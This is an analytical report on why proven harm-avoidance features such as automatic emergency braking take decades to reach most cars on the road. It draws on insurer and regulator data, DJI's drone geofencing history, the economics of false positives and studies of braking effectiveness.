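# Why proven harm-avoidance features are slow to reach consumer autonomous products

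## From a working prototype to a feature in every product

A harm-avoidance feature detects a likely harm and makes a machine stop, steer away, refuse or warn. It may brake a car before it hits a cyclist, turn a robotic lawn mower away from a hedgehog, hold a drone back from a tree, or stop a table saw's blade when it touches skin. A working version can exist for years before anyone can buy it, and for decades before most owners of that kind of product have it.

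Cars are a good case for measuring the delay because researchers can match equipment records to vehicle registrations. The main example here is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. The basic version responds to vehicles ahead, and pedestrian AEB also responds to pedestrians and cyclists.

### Four stages, and who controls them

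A feature moves from the laboratory to everyday use in four stages, and different people make the decision at each one. First, someone shows that the feature works. Makers then sell it as an option, and later fit it as standard on new products. Finally, most products in use have it.

Mainly, the maker's engineers and outside researchers are the ones who show that a feature works. The evidence for automatic emergency braking (AEB) is strong, and much of it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), both funded by US car insurers. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), a slide presentation from the two institutes, reports 50% fewer crashes with AEB and 27% fewer with AEB that detects pedestrians, counting only the type of crash each system targets.

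Averages like these can hide the conditions in which a feature does badly. PARTS, a partnership in which automakers pool data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, looked for such conditions in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), which linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Among cars that struck another from behind, cars with AEB were more common than average when the driver was older, the road curved or the surface was wintry. The analysts could not tell whether AEB was on at the time, so these conditions are worth investigating but are not yet proven failures.

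Researchers also have to count false positives, which are interventions when there was no real hazard, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow creates a new danger. As late as November 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, was asking the public for data on false-positive braking (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

While a feature is optional, the maker decides which models offer it, at what price and in which package, and the buyer decides whether to buy it. HLDI's *Predicted availability and fitment of safety features on registered vehicles* (2017) notes that new safety features tend to appear first on luxury cars, which sell in small numbers. In model year 2016, about 45% of model lines offered AEB as standard or optional equipment, but only 8.7% of that year's vehicles in PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems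 (ADAS)* (2024) had it.

Even where AEB was available as an option, many buyers declined it. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimates that in 2023, AEB was standard on 20.6% of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7%, and that 27.5% of vehicles had it. If that 27.5% includes every vehicle with standard AEB, buyers took the option on roughly 44% of the vehicles that offered it.

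Once a feature is standard, a buyer can avoid it only by choosing another product. The maker still decides, but several outsiders can now lean on the decision:

- A committee may write a safety standard, a set of requirements and tests that binds only where law or contract makes it so.
- A testing body may publish a consumer rating, a score from an independent or government test that makers may use in marketing.
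- Insurers may reward the feature through their prices, or pay for research on it.
- A legislature or regulator may impose a mandate, a legal duty to fit the feature or reach a level of performance before sale.
- Courts apply product liability, the maker's legal duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes.

Makers can also act together through a voluntary commitment, a public pledge that isn't legally enforceable. Twenty automakers made one on automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 2016 and met its last target in 2026, when a federal mandate was still years away, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

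AEB went through this stage quickly. PARTS counted it on 4% of new vehicles in model year 2015 and 94% in model year 2023, while pedestrian AEB went from 1.4% to 91.9%. The counts cover nine manufacturers with about 80% of the US market, and the 2023 figures include only vehicles built by the end of July. Making a feature standard also spreads its cost to buyers who would have declined it. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) describes critics, some of them in Congress, who blame advanced technology for higher car prices.

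Fleet share measures progress in the final stage. It is the share of all products in use, not only new ones, that have the feature. Owners largely control it by deciding when to replace old machines. They can also switch a feature off if the design allows it. Moore reported that observers who checked cars at dealerships found front crash prevention turned on in 93% of them in both a 2018 study and a 2024 study. Systems that help prevent drifting out of a lane were on in 51% of cars in the first study and 87% in the second. Drivers evidently leave automatic emergency braking on, so its fleet share is a fair guide to how many cars have working protection.

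The person at risk may have no part in these decisions. A table saw mostly threatens its user, who is often also its buyer. A mower or a drone can cause third-party harm, meaning harm to someone or something other than the product's owner or user, such as a neighbour's child or a passing animal. An animal can't buy the product or sue its maker. AEB can protect both users and third parties, since a rear-end crash can injure people in both cars, but pedestrian AEB mainly protects people outside the car.

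Work vehicles show the problem more clearly, because a business usually buys them and much of the danger is to strangers. When IIHS (2026) first ran its crash-avoidance tests on cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, marginal and poor ratings were common. At least one vehicle did well in each test, so the technology was available.

### How long the last stage takes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) first appeared in model year 2006. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) estimates that about 5% of registered US vehicles had it in 2018. The share reached 18% in 2021, according to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2022). In 2023, 28% of registered vehicles had AEB, compared with 94% of new vehicles.

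The gap exists because people replace their cars slowly. The average passenger vehicle in the United States is 12.8 years old, up about 10% in ten years, according to the nonprofit National Safety Council. Half the cars on the road can therefore lack a feature that almost every new car has had for some time.

HLDI forecasts fleet share by combining a count of cars with a curve for the feature. Its analysts first sort every model line in every model year by whether the feature is standard, optional or unavailable, and match this to registrations. They use the identification numbers of individual cars, supplied by 13 manufacturers, to estimate how many buyers took the option, and extend the pattern to similar cars from other makers. To project the fleet in the 2024 bulletin, they assume that new-car sales start from a recent average and grow by 0.7% a year, and that older cars leave the fleet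 at the rates seen over the past 30 years, with those rates falling slightly with each model year.

The curve comes from a regression with only two inputs, calendar year and model year. In symbols, the share of cars from model year *m* that have the feature available in calendar year *t* is

p(m, t) = Φ(a + b·t + c·m)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and past data fix the numbers a, b and c. Averaging p over all model years, with each weighted by the number of its cars still registered, gives the share of the fleet for which the feature is available. A similar calculation that allows for the estimated take-up of options gives the share that actually has it.

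HLDI's short-range forecasts have tended to be too low. In 2017 it expected about 5% of vehicles to have AEB in 2021, less than a third of the share it later estimated for that year. That forecast already accounted for the automakers' pledge, so it was most likely too low because they added AEB well before their deadline. In 2019 HLDI forecast 24% for 2023, which was much closer to the eventual 28%.

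HLDI's long-range forecast for AEB has barely changed. In 2017 HLDI predicted that 95% of registered vehicles would have the feature in 2045, and its 2024 bulletin gives the same year. New-car sales matter more in the short run. *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (HLDI, 2020) includes a second scenario in which sales fall as they did in the recession of 2007–09. This lowered the forecast for 2024 from 30% to 25% but delayed the 95% date by only a year. By the 2040s nearly all the cars without AEB will be very old, so the date will depend mostly on how long people keep them. The exact year is uncertain because the forecast curve is built to flatten as it nears 100%, and HLDI notes that no feature has yet reached that level.

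In 2022 HLDI forecast that 43% of the fleet would have AEB in 2026. Its 2024 bulletin forecast 51% for 2028. Interpolating linearly between the 2023 estimate and that figure gives about 42% for 2026, so the older forecast still looks about right. The latest update, from May 2025, forecasts 55% for 2029, according to the National Safety Council. These forecasts imply that half the fleet will have AEB around 2028, some 22 years after the first cars with it went on sale.

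Even after a law requires a safety feature on new vehicles, the feature can take more than two decades to reach nearly all vehicles on the road. US law has required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, on new light vehicles since September 2011, and HLDI forecasts that it will reach 95% of registered vehicles in 2034. Rear cameras have been required since May 2018 and are forecast to reach 95% in 2040. Both features would therefore take 22 or 23 years, as would AEB, counting from 2023, when nearly every new car had it.

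### Features that spread slowly and features that stall

Curve-adaptive headlights, which turn the beam into a bend as the driver steers, came to market two years before AEB, and HLDI's data linked them to lower rates of insurance claims. Yet in 2019 IIHS expected them to gain only about one percentage point a year and reach 10% of the fleet by 2023, and they reached just 7%. The table compares them with three other features, using HLDI's 2024 figures and, for 2029, the newer forecasts that the National Safety Council reports.

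| Feature | First model year | Mandate on new US cars | Share of registered vehicles, 2023 | Forecast for 2029 | Forecast year for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 2011 | 80% (standard or optional) | not given | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 2018 | 57% | 78% | 2040 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | none | 7% | 16% | after 2050 |
| Front AEB | 2006 | not yet in effect | 28% | 55% | 2045 |

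The share of model lines with adaptive headlights as standard also fell for a while, dropping from 15% in 2015 until model year 2020 before recovering to 15% in 2023. HLDI suggests this may be because the IIHS headlight ratings showed that some ordinary LED headlights light the road well enough to earn the top score without turning. If so, part of the stall reflects the use of a cheaper substitute and is no great loss to safety, though the lower claim rates suggest that adaptive headlights offered some benefit.

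Curve-adaptive headlights can therefore fairly be called "rarely adopted", but AEB was adopted slowly. It was rare for its first nine years, then became almost universal on new cars over the next eight. Later features can spread faster. Ten years after launch, automatic braking for reversing was standard on 23% of model lines, compared with 7% for front AEB at the same age. Makers may also withdraw a feature after launch, in which case its early sales figures are a bad guide to later adoption.

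A low fleet share is weak evidence that anyone is delaying a feature, because even if a carmaker put it on every new car from tomorrow, it would take two decades to reach nearly all of that maker's cars on the road. There are four main explanations for the earlier delay, between the first convincing demonstration and the point at which the feature becomes standard. Buyers may be unwilling to pay for a feature that mostly protects other people. The technology may be less ready than a demonstration suggests, missing real hazards or reacting to false ones too often for a product on general sale. Makers may build only what standards and ratings test. Product liability may be the deciding factor, although people disagree about whether the fear of lawsuits pushes makers to add a feature or to keep it off the market.

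## The view that buyers will not pay to protect others

A buyer who pays for a harm-avoidance feature often gets only part of the benefit. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking mainly protects people who had no say in the purchase, and a drone that will not take off beside a runway protects aircraft passengers. Economists call a benefit to people outside the sale a positive externality and expect markets to supply too little of any product that has one.

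### The buyer's sum and society's sum

Let b be the benefit to the owner in dollars, including avoided repairs, injuries and lost time, and e the benefit to everyone else. The cost, c, is the price plus any nuisance, such as false alarms or delays. The weight the owner gives to other people is a. At a = 0 the owner ignores them, and at a = 1 a dollar of benefit to a stranger counts as much as a dollar to the owner. The buyer wants the feature if

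b + a·e ≥ c

and society as a whole gains if

b + e ≥ c

The left side of the buyer's condition is the most the buyer would pay. Leard's *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?* applied the same kind of test to self-driving cars: people buy the technology if their willingness to pay exceeds its cost.

A hypothetical feature costs c = $100 and is worth b = $40 to its buyer and e = $200 to other people. A buyer who gives the benefit to others a weight of a = 0.1 values the feature at 40 + 0.1 × 200 = $60 and declines. Because the feature is worth $240 in all and costs $100, society loses $140 with each lost sale. The buyer would change their mind once a reached (c − b)/e = 60/200 = 0.3.

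Making the feature better at protecting others would do little to increase sales. If engineers doubled e to $400, the buyer's valuation would rise only to $80. Cutting the cost to $60 would be enough to persuade the buyer, and so would a $40 discount from an insurer. Insurers have a reason to offer one because liability policies pay for much of the harm drivers do to others. The insurer therefore gains part of e, and a discount passes some of that gain to the owner.

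Drivers also endanger one another, so they might support a rule requiring features they would not buy by choice. Suppose every driver faces the same numbers, and the benefits to others all go to other drivers. If everyone buys, each driver pays $100 and gains $240, of which $200 comes from the features on other people's cars. A driver who declines still gets that $200 and saves $100, losing only a $40 benefit. So everyone declines, and each driver is $140 worse off than if everyone had bought. A driver can consistently refuse the option and still support a law that makes all drivers buy it. Owners of mowers and drones get no such return, since the hedgehogs and airline passengers they endanger pose no similar danger to them.

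### What buyers took when they had the choice

Purchases are better evidence than surveys, because survey respondents don't have to spend any money. HLDI's 2017 bulletin compared the number of registered US vehicles from model lines that offered a feature, as standard or as an option, with the number that had it. The last column below is the ratio of the two.

| Feature, 2016 | Available on | Fitted to | Fitted as a share of available |
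|---|---|---|---|
| Rear camera | 35% | 24% | 69% |
| Blind spot monitoring | 13% | 7% | 54% |
| Rear parking sensors | 32.5% | 17% | 52% |
| Lane departure warning | 10% | 4.6% | 46% |
| Adaptive headlights | 6.6% | 2.7% | 41% |
| Front crash prevention, including warning-only systems | 12% | 4.4% | 37% |
| AEB | 6% | about 1% | about 17% |

AEB comes last, as the theory would suggest. Cameras and parking sensors make parking easier and protect the owner's bumper, while AEB often prevents damage to someone else's car. Part of the difference is that cameras were already standard on many cars. HLDI's figures make it possible to exclude vehicles that had parking sensors as standard. On the rest, buyers chose the sensors about 48% of the time, compared with at most about one in six for AEB.

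The comparison is still rough. HLDI had take-up records for only about a tenth of the registrations where a feature was optional, and estimated the rest. It did not have the price of each option, and AEB was newer than parking sensors and cameras. AEB take-up rose to roughly 44% by 2023. People are unlikely to have become that much more considerate in seven years, so lower prices, better systems, wider knowledge or a different mix of cars probably account for most of the rise.

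Surveys suggest that owners are motivated by their own interests. Pieters (2019), in *Morality in the preference for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, cites a Dutch study by Harms and Dekker of people whose cars already had driver assistance. Among business drivers, 12% gave road safety as the most important reason for having it and 37% gave comfort. Another 42% said that it came as part of a package and was not an informed choice. Pieters separates "internal" safety, for the driver and passengers, from "external" safety, for other road users. The Dutch question did not make that distinction, so at most 12% of business drivers mainly wanted to protect others, and the share was probably lower.

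### Who gains when a car brakes itself

The argument also assumes that e is large compared with b. US insurance claims offer a rough check, because different types of coverage pay for different victims. Collision coverage pays for damage to the policyholder's own car. Property damage liability pays for damage an at-fault driver does to other people's vehicles and property, and bodily injury liability pays for injuries to people outside that driver's car.

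HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) used these differences. Mazda supplied the identification numbers of cars with each feature, and the analysts compared those cars' insurance claims with those of Mazdas without it. The data covered 11.3 million vehicle years, where one vehicle year is one car insured for a year. The regressions controlled for the car's model and age, the state, local vehicle density, and the driver's age, gender and marital status, among other things.

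Cars with the most basic package, AEB with a collision warning, had 3% fewer claims for damage to the owner's car and 13% fewer for damage to other people's property. Because the average claim was about 4% larger in both categories, total losses on the owner's car hardly changed (0.97 × 1.04 ≈ 1.01), while losses for other people's property fell by about 10% (0.87 × 1.04 ≈ 0.90). Injury claims from people outside the car fell by 9%, while injury claims under the policies that cover the car's own occupants did not change significantly. The owner's insurer and strangers therefore got most of the measurable gain from early AEB.

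Later packages did more for the owner. Each row of the table adds to the row above it.

| Mazda package | Losses on the owner's car | Losses on others' property |
|---|---|---|
| AEB and collision warning | almost no change | −10% |
| + adaptive cruise control (which keeps a distance from the car ahead), lane departure warning and high-beam assist | +2%* | −14% |
| + lane departure prevention | −3% | −21% |
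| + pedestrian detection | −14%* | −33% |
| + driver attention alert | −14%* | −27% |
| + automatic braking in reverse | −11%* | −37% |

*Not statistically significant.

The larger packages came on newer cars with better versions of the same systems, so the added features do not account for all of the improvement. Few recent Mazdas lack AEB, so the comparison group is small and the later estimates are less certain. Even so, the number of claims for damage to the owner's car fell by 16% with the package that added pedestrian detection, compared with 5% for the package before it, and both results were statistically significant.

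The average claim rose partly because crashes destroy expensive sensors. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) adds that the systems mostly prevent slow crashes, so the remaining crashes cost more on average. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI’s Moore Says Crash Avoidance Systems Lower Overall Losses* (2026) reports the same pattern for crash avoidance systems generally, with repairs costing more but insurers paying out less in total.

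These percentages do not directly measure b and e, because they apply to different pools of money. They also leave out the time, stress and higher premiums that a crash brings an insured driver, all of which belong in b, so an owner may gain a good deal from AEB even when losses on their own car stay flat. The Mazda results support the idea that others gain more from basic AEB than the owner's repair bills would suggest. They also imply that b can grow as engineers improve a feature, until buyers want it for their own sake.

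### DJI's no-fly zones

Protective features mostly cost car buyers money, but for drone buyers the larger drawback can be lost freedom. The best-documented example comes from DJI, a Chinese company that makes more drones than any other. In 2013, although no law required it, DJI introduced geofencing, which compares the drone's satellite position with a stored map and stops it from flying in restricted areas.

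DJI first blocked its drones from flying near airports. It extended the blocks to other places in 2015 and 2016, after a drone came down in the grounds of the White House, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). Leswing's *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (2015) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security issued an alert in August 2015 after drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport three days in a row.

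A pilot with a legitimate reason to fly in a blocked zone had to apply to DJI, whose staff reviewed the request before issuing an unlocking licence. DJI then replaced the block with a warning that the pilot can override. DJI (2024) announced the change in January 2024 for ten European countries, including Germany, France and the UK. Three more followed in June 2024, and DJI scheduled the rest of the EU for January 2025. The change took effect in the US on January 13, 2025.

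DJI (2025) argued that the rules had caught up with the technology and that responsibility belongs with the pilot. It pointed to Remote ID, which broadcasts the location of a drone and its operator, as a better tool for enforcement. The new warnings also use official maps from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a follow-up, DJI said its old zones had followed an international airport template that did not always match the FAA's boundaries, so pilots could be unsure where they were allowed to fly.

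DJI argued largely that blocking flights hurt its customers. Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, told Hollister in the Verge interview *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying* that around half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace. A roof surveyor there could get FAA permission for a set period and then lose the job while waiting for DJI to unlock the drone. Firefighters and police sometimes lost minutes or hours. DJI could not name a case in which a delay had led to a death, although Wayne Baker, who is in charge of public safety at the company, thought it reasonable to infer some harm. Welsh compared the block to a car that refused to go where its driver had permission to go, and said of the owners, "I think they would switch to a different brand."

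Neither US nor European rules had required the block. Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* notes that the FAA does not make manufacturers lock pilots out of no-fly zones. US pilots need permission to enter controlled airspace, which an automated system called LAANC can often grant immediately, and recreational pilots must take safety training. Remote ID is also mandatory, but Welsh noted that drones under 250 grams are exempt. In the EU, manufacturers must let users download and display the official maps of restricted zones, and operators must have the latest version before flying, but the law leaves the decision to the pilot.

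Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was especially worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. A former member of a team that protected restricted airspace from drones made a similar point in Commercial UAV News. Dozens of times, the team had watched a pilot switch a DJI drone off and on, trying to work out why its motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before takeoff. The writer expected more incidents without geofencing and thought Remote ID was a poor substitute, because it has technical limits and many older drones probably don't comply with it.

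Both sides agree that a determined pilot could bypass the geofence. Welsh said that wrapping the satellite receiver in tin foil would be enough. Geofencing mainly stopped careless or ill-informed pilots, who may well outnumber the determined ones.

The evidence on what happened afterwards is limited. DJI reported "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe but gave no figures. Critics of the US decision pointed to a collision days earlier, in which a DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The old system was still in place then, so removing it can't have caused the collision. DJI had put a zone over the fires, but pilots could unlock it themselves because firefighters needed to fly there, and drones receive temporary restrictions only if their owners connect to the internet. Remote ID was also not mandatory for the drone, because it weighed less than 250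 grams.

Weak demand explains part of this history. Government users had asked DJI to remove the block since its early days, and the *Commercial UAV News* writer knew of no other manufacturer that had gone as far. Yet DJI kept it for more than a decade, so customers' dislike alone can't explain the timing. The same writer called the original decision sound self-preservation, since drones that endanger aircraft are bad for business. If so, DJI had a private reason to protect third parties, and that reason weakened once regulators had tools of their own. heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* called it unclear whether US restrictions on the company had also played a part. DJI denied any political motive. The pressure has since grown. In August 2026, US regulators proposed banning some models they had already approved (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones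 it already approved*).

Hollister asked whether regulators had declined to require geofencing because most drones already had it. Welsh disagreed, arguing that other brands would still have needed a rule and that regulators had probably seen how much work processing requests would take. If Hollister was right, a voluntary feature can weaken the case for a mandate and then disappear, leaving neither in place.

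### Ignorance, comfort and shared parts

Buyers who decline a feature may care about others but not know what the feature does. In the invented example, the buyer with a = 0.1 valued the feature at $60. A buyer with a = 0.5 who wrongly believes that e is $40 also values it at $60, since 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 60. Both decline, so sales figures don't distinguish them. If both were told that e is really $200, the second buyer's valuation would rise to $140, well above the price, while the first buyer, who already knew this, would still decline.

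The case of the Dutch business drivers who got their features in a package suggests that ignorance, or at least inattention, is common. Published ratings are one source of better information, but better information may not always help. Pieters warns that telling people how few others have a feature could make them more comfortable going without it.

Survey evidence also suggests that driver assistance can sell well. McKinsey's *Hands off* reports that only 5% of electric-car buyers wanted no driver assistance, and less than 1% in the premium segments. Among people likely to buy a system that can drive the car by itself in some conditions, half would pay a one-time $9,999 for it. These are survey answers, and the price question went only to likely buyers. They are also compatible with the theory. A car that drives itself on the motorway gives its owner comfort and free time, so b is high,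 and demand for those benefits doesn't show that buyers will pay for the safety of others.

Demand for other features may still lead carmakers to add ones that protect other people. The forward-facing camera in a Mazda serves automatic emergency braking (AEB), lane keeping and automatic high beams, and adaptive cruise control uses a front radar. Once a carmaker has installed these parts for features that buyers want, adding AEB may cost little. If the cost c in the invented example fell from $100 to $35, even a buyer who cared nothing for other people would buy the feature.

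Shared parts may also help to explain why carmakers made AEB standard even though many buyers had declined it as an option.

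## The view that most prototypes are not ready for sale

On this view, most of the delay between prototype and standard feature is ordinary development time. A feature can work in a demonstration under conditions its designers chose, but a product has to work in rain, glare and darkness, with dirt on the lens and years of wear on the sensors, at a price people will pay. Some buyers who declined early AEB may have doubted that it worked well enough, and they may have been right.

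Even one emergency stop takes many steps. As Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, the system uses a camera, radar or both to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists ahead. Its software then has fractions of a second to calculate distances, predict a collision, allow for what the driver and other people are doing, and decide how hard to brake and when to stop braking.

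### Missed hazards and false positives

A detector can miss a real hazard or produce a false positive. Designers trade one error for the other by setting a threshold. Suppose the software estimates the probability that something ahead is a real hazard, and the machine stops when that probability is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false positives. To reduce both errors, engineers need better sensors or better software.

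The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let L be the loss that a justified stop prevents and N the cost of a needless one. Stopping is worthwhile if

p·L > (1 − p)·N, or equivalently p > N/(N + L)

If a needless pause costs a mower's owner 10 cents and an injury costs $10,000, the mower should stop whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 1 in 100,000. If a car's needless stop costs $1,000 on average because it might cause a crash, and an injury still costs $10,000, the car should brake only when that chance is above 9%. These figures are invented, but they show why a carmaker needs much stronger evidence of a hazard than a mower maker does. Both thresholds also assume that whoever sets them counts everyone's losses. An owner who bears the cost of needless stops and cares little about a stranger's injury will want a higher threshold.

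### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Imagine a home machine that runs for 1,000 hours a year and meets 2 real hazards in that time. It catches 95% of them, but it also stops wrongly once every 2 hours. In a year it makes 1.9 justified stops on average and 500 unjustified ones. If d is the share of hazards it catches, h the number of hazards a year and f the number of false positives a year, then

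share of stops that are justified = d·h/(d·h + f) = 1.9/501.9 ≈ 0.38%

Catching every hazard would raise the share of justified stops to only 0.40%. For half the stops to be justified, false positives would have to fall by a factor of 263, to 1.9 a year, or about one every 526 operating hours.

The same machine could do well in a demonstration. Suppose its designers stage 20 hazards over 10 hours. If it catches 19 and stops needlessly about 5 times, 79% of its stops are justified. That share is higher than before because hazards are a thousand times more frequent, not because the detector has improved.

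Engineers also need a long time to prove that they have fixed the problem. If false positives occur at random and a machine runs for T hours without one, its makers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/T an hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 526 hours therefore takes nearly 1,600 hours without a false positive, or more than a year and a half of normal use by one machine. A fleet of test machines would shorten the test, but engineers could have to start again after a major software change. Missed hazards are even harder to measure, since 50 machines in ordinary use for a year would encounter only about 100 hazards in total.

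An owner of the original machine would see 263 needless stops for every useful one. At 30 seconds each, the needless stops would waste more than four hours a year. The owner might not recognise the useful stops, because the harm never happened. After a few weeks, the owner could reasonably assume that the next stop was also a mistake and switch the feature off.

If half of all owners switch off a detector that catches 95% of hazards, it protects against only 47.5% of them across all the machines in use. A version that catches 70% and that everyone leaves on would prevent more harm, so a maker can have a good safety reason to accept more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false positives. AEB seems to have few enough false positives for most drivers, since Moore's observers found that nearly all of them leave it on.

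### What AEB does in real traffic

Published estimates of the benefit range from about a tenth to a half, largely because researchers count different crashes. The higher figures come from studies of the crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) should prevent. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimated that AEB cut rear-end crashes by 49%, counting only crashes in which the car with AEB hit the vehicle in front.

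The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled, so they measured exposure to traffic by how often other drivers hit it from behind, which the car's own AEB should have little effect on. If cars without AEB hit another vehicle as often as they were hit, and cars with AEB did so half as often as they were hit, the estimated reduction would be 50%. The analysts then adjusted for differences such as driver age, weather and speed limit. They also lowered the estimates for model years from 2020 onwards, because few new cars lack AEB and new cars crash less regardless.

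PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found that AEB reduced crashes with a moderate or worse injury by 55% and those with a serious or fatal injury by 42%. Pedestrian AEB reduced crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 8.5%, compared with the 27% that Moore reported.

PARTS's method would overstate AEB's benefit if false positives led other drivers to hit cars with AEB from behind, since those crashes would raise the comparison figure. The bias is probably small, because a study that didn't use this comparison reached a similar result. In that study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police reports from 25 states to measure how often pickups hit other vehicles per year of registration. AEB cut the rate by 43%, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic brakes cut crashes studies say*.

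The lower figures come from economists who counted all crashes. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) linked every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to police accident reports. They studied driver assistance features as a package, including AEB, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and blind spot systems. Their main worry was that careful drivers might choose safer cars, which would make the technology look more effective than it is.

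To reduce this problem, they used the fact that carmakers add driver assistance to different versions, or trims, of the same model in different years. The Acura MDX, an SUV, is their example. The top trims offered driver assistance from model year 2015 and the middle trims from 2018, while the lowest trims never offered it during the study. The economists could compare the top trim's accident record before and after 2015 with the change in the middle trim over the same model years. Their regression had the form

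A = exp(β·S + u + v)

where A is the number of accidents among cars of one trim and model year in one calendar year, and S is 1 if that trim offered driver assistance and 0 if not. The term u covers everything else about the trim in that calendar year, and v does the same for the model year. The proportional fall in accidents is 1 − exp(β).

| Accidents in Texas | Estimated change with driver assistance |
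|---|---|
| All single-vehicle | −14% |
| All multi-vehicle | −11% |
| Fatal single-vehicle | −32% |
| Fatal multi-vehicle | −1% (95% range: −22% to +28%) |

The method relies on buyers not switching trims just to get driver assistance. The economists checked the owners' age, income, education and other traits, most of which barely changed when the features arrived. Before they bought such cars, buyers' crash rates had also followed much the same path as everyone else's. The estimates already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took because they trusted the technology.

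The result changed a lot during the research. An earlier version, Maheshri, Winston and Wu's *AI at the Wheel* (2024), estimated that driver assistance cut all accidents by over 50% and fatal ones by nearly two thirds. The economists later added data on registered cars that had not crashed and controlled for model year. Without that control, the earlier estimate may have included the effects of other advantages of newer cars.

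### Why the estimates differ

The 49% and 11% figures measure different things. PARTS based its AEB estimate on about 583,000 cars that had hit the vehicle in front, or 8% of the 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles in its data. If AEB prevented half of these crashes, the total number of crashes would fall by only about 4%.

By the same calculation, AEB alone probably can't account for the whole fall in Texas. Lane and blind spot systems may explain some of the rest, as may crashes outside PARTS's definition, such as pile-ups of three or more cars. But PARTS found that lane departure warning alone had no significant effect on how often cars ran off the road, and that adding lane keeping cut these crashes by about 5%. The Texas estimates for single-vehicle accidents are much larger. The two studies count different crashes, but that doesn't obviously explain the gap. Selection bias may still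 affect either study.

The Texas study also counted a car as having driver assistance even if its trim only offered it as an option. Maheshri and colleagues had no record of who bought the option but thought most buyers of those trims did. HLDI's take-up figures cast some doubt on that. If many buyers declined the option, the features work better than the Texas estimates suggest.

Both research groups found signs that the technology improved after it went on sale. The Texas effects were smaller in the first model year with driver assistance than in later ones, either because carmakers improved the systems or because drivers learned to use them. PARTS estimated that AEB prevented 46% of its target crashes in model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in 2021 to 2023, so early AEB was already useful, though less mature.

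### Cars that brake for nothing

Drivers have complained about false positives for years. Claims Journal (2019) reported that more than 840 owners of Nissan Rogue SUVs had complained that their cars braked with nothing ahead. NHTSA had reports of 14 crashes and five injuries. Nissan offered owners a free software update.

A much larger investigation covers about 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or said it was normal. NHTSA recorded a similar dispute over the Volkswagen Atlas in *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) and over two other Honda models in a 2025 file with the same title. A manufacturer and an owner may sincerely disagree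 about whether a stop was a false positive, especially if the system responded to a real object that the driver had already judged harmless.

False positives also affect heavy trucks. In *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), NHTSA described 347 reports about Freightliner and Western Star trucks, including one that involved a death. Their maker, Daimler, said most false positives were very brief and slowed the truck by five miles per hour.

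In May 2026 Hyundai recalled Tucson SUVs and Santa Cruz pickups because software in the front camera could trigger the brakes unexpectedly, as NTD reported in *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Consumer Reports (2026) noted four crashes, and in each, another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Crashes alleged |
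|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 156,376 | 264 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | about 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 0.9 | 4 |

Drivers filed reports on only one or two of every thousand vehicles. The actual number of false positives is certainly higher, because most drivers who feel a brief, harmless jolt won't write to a regulator. The reports are better evidence that false positives can cause crashes than of how often false positives happen.

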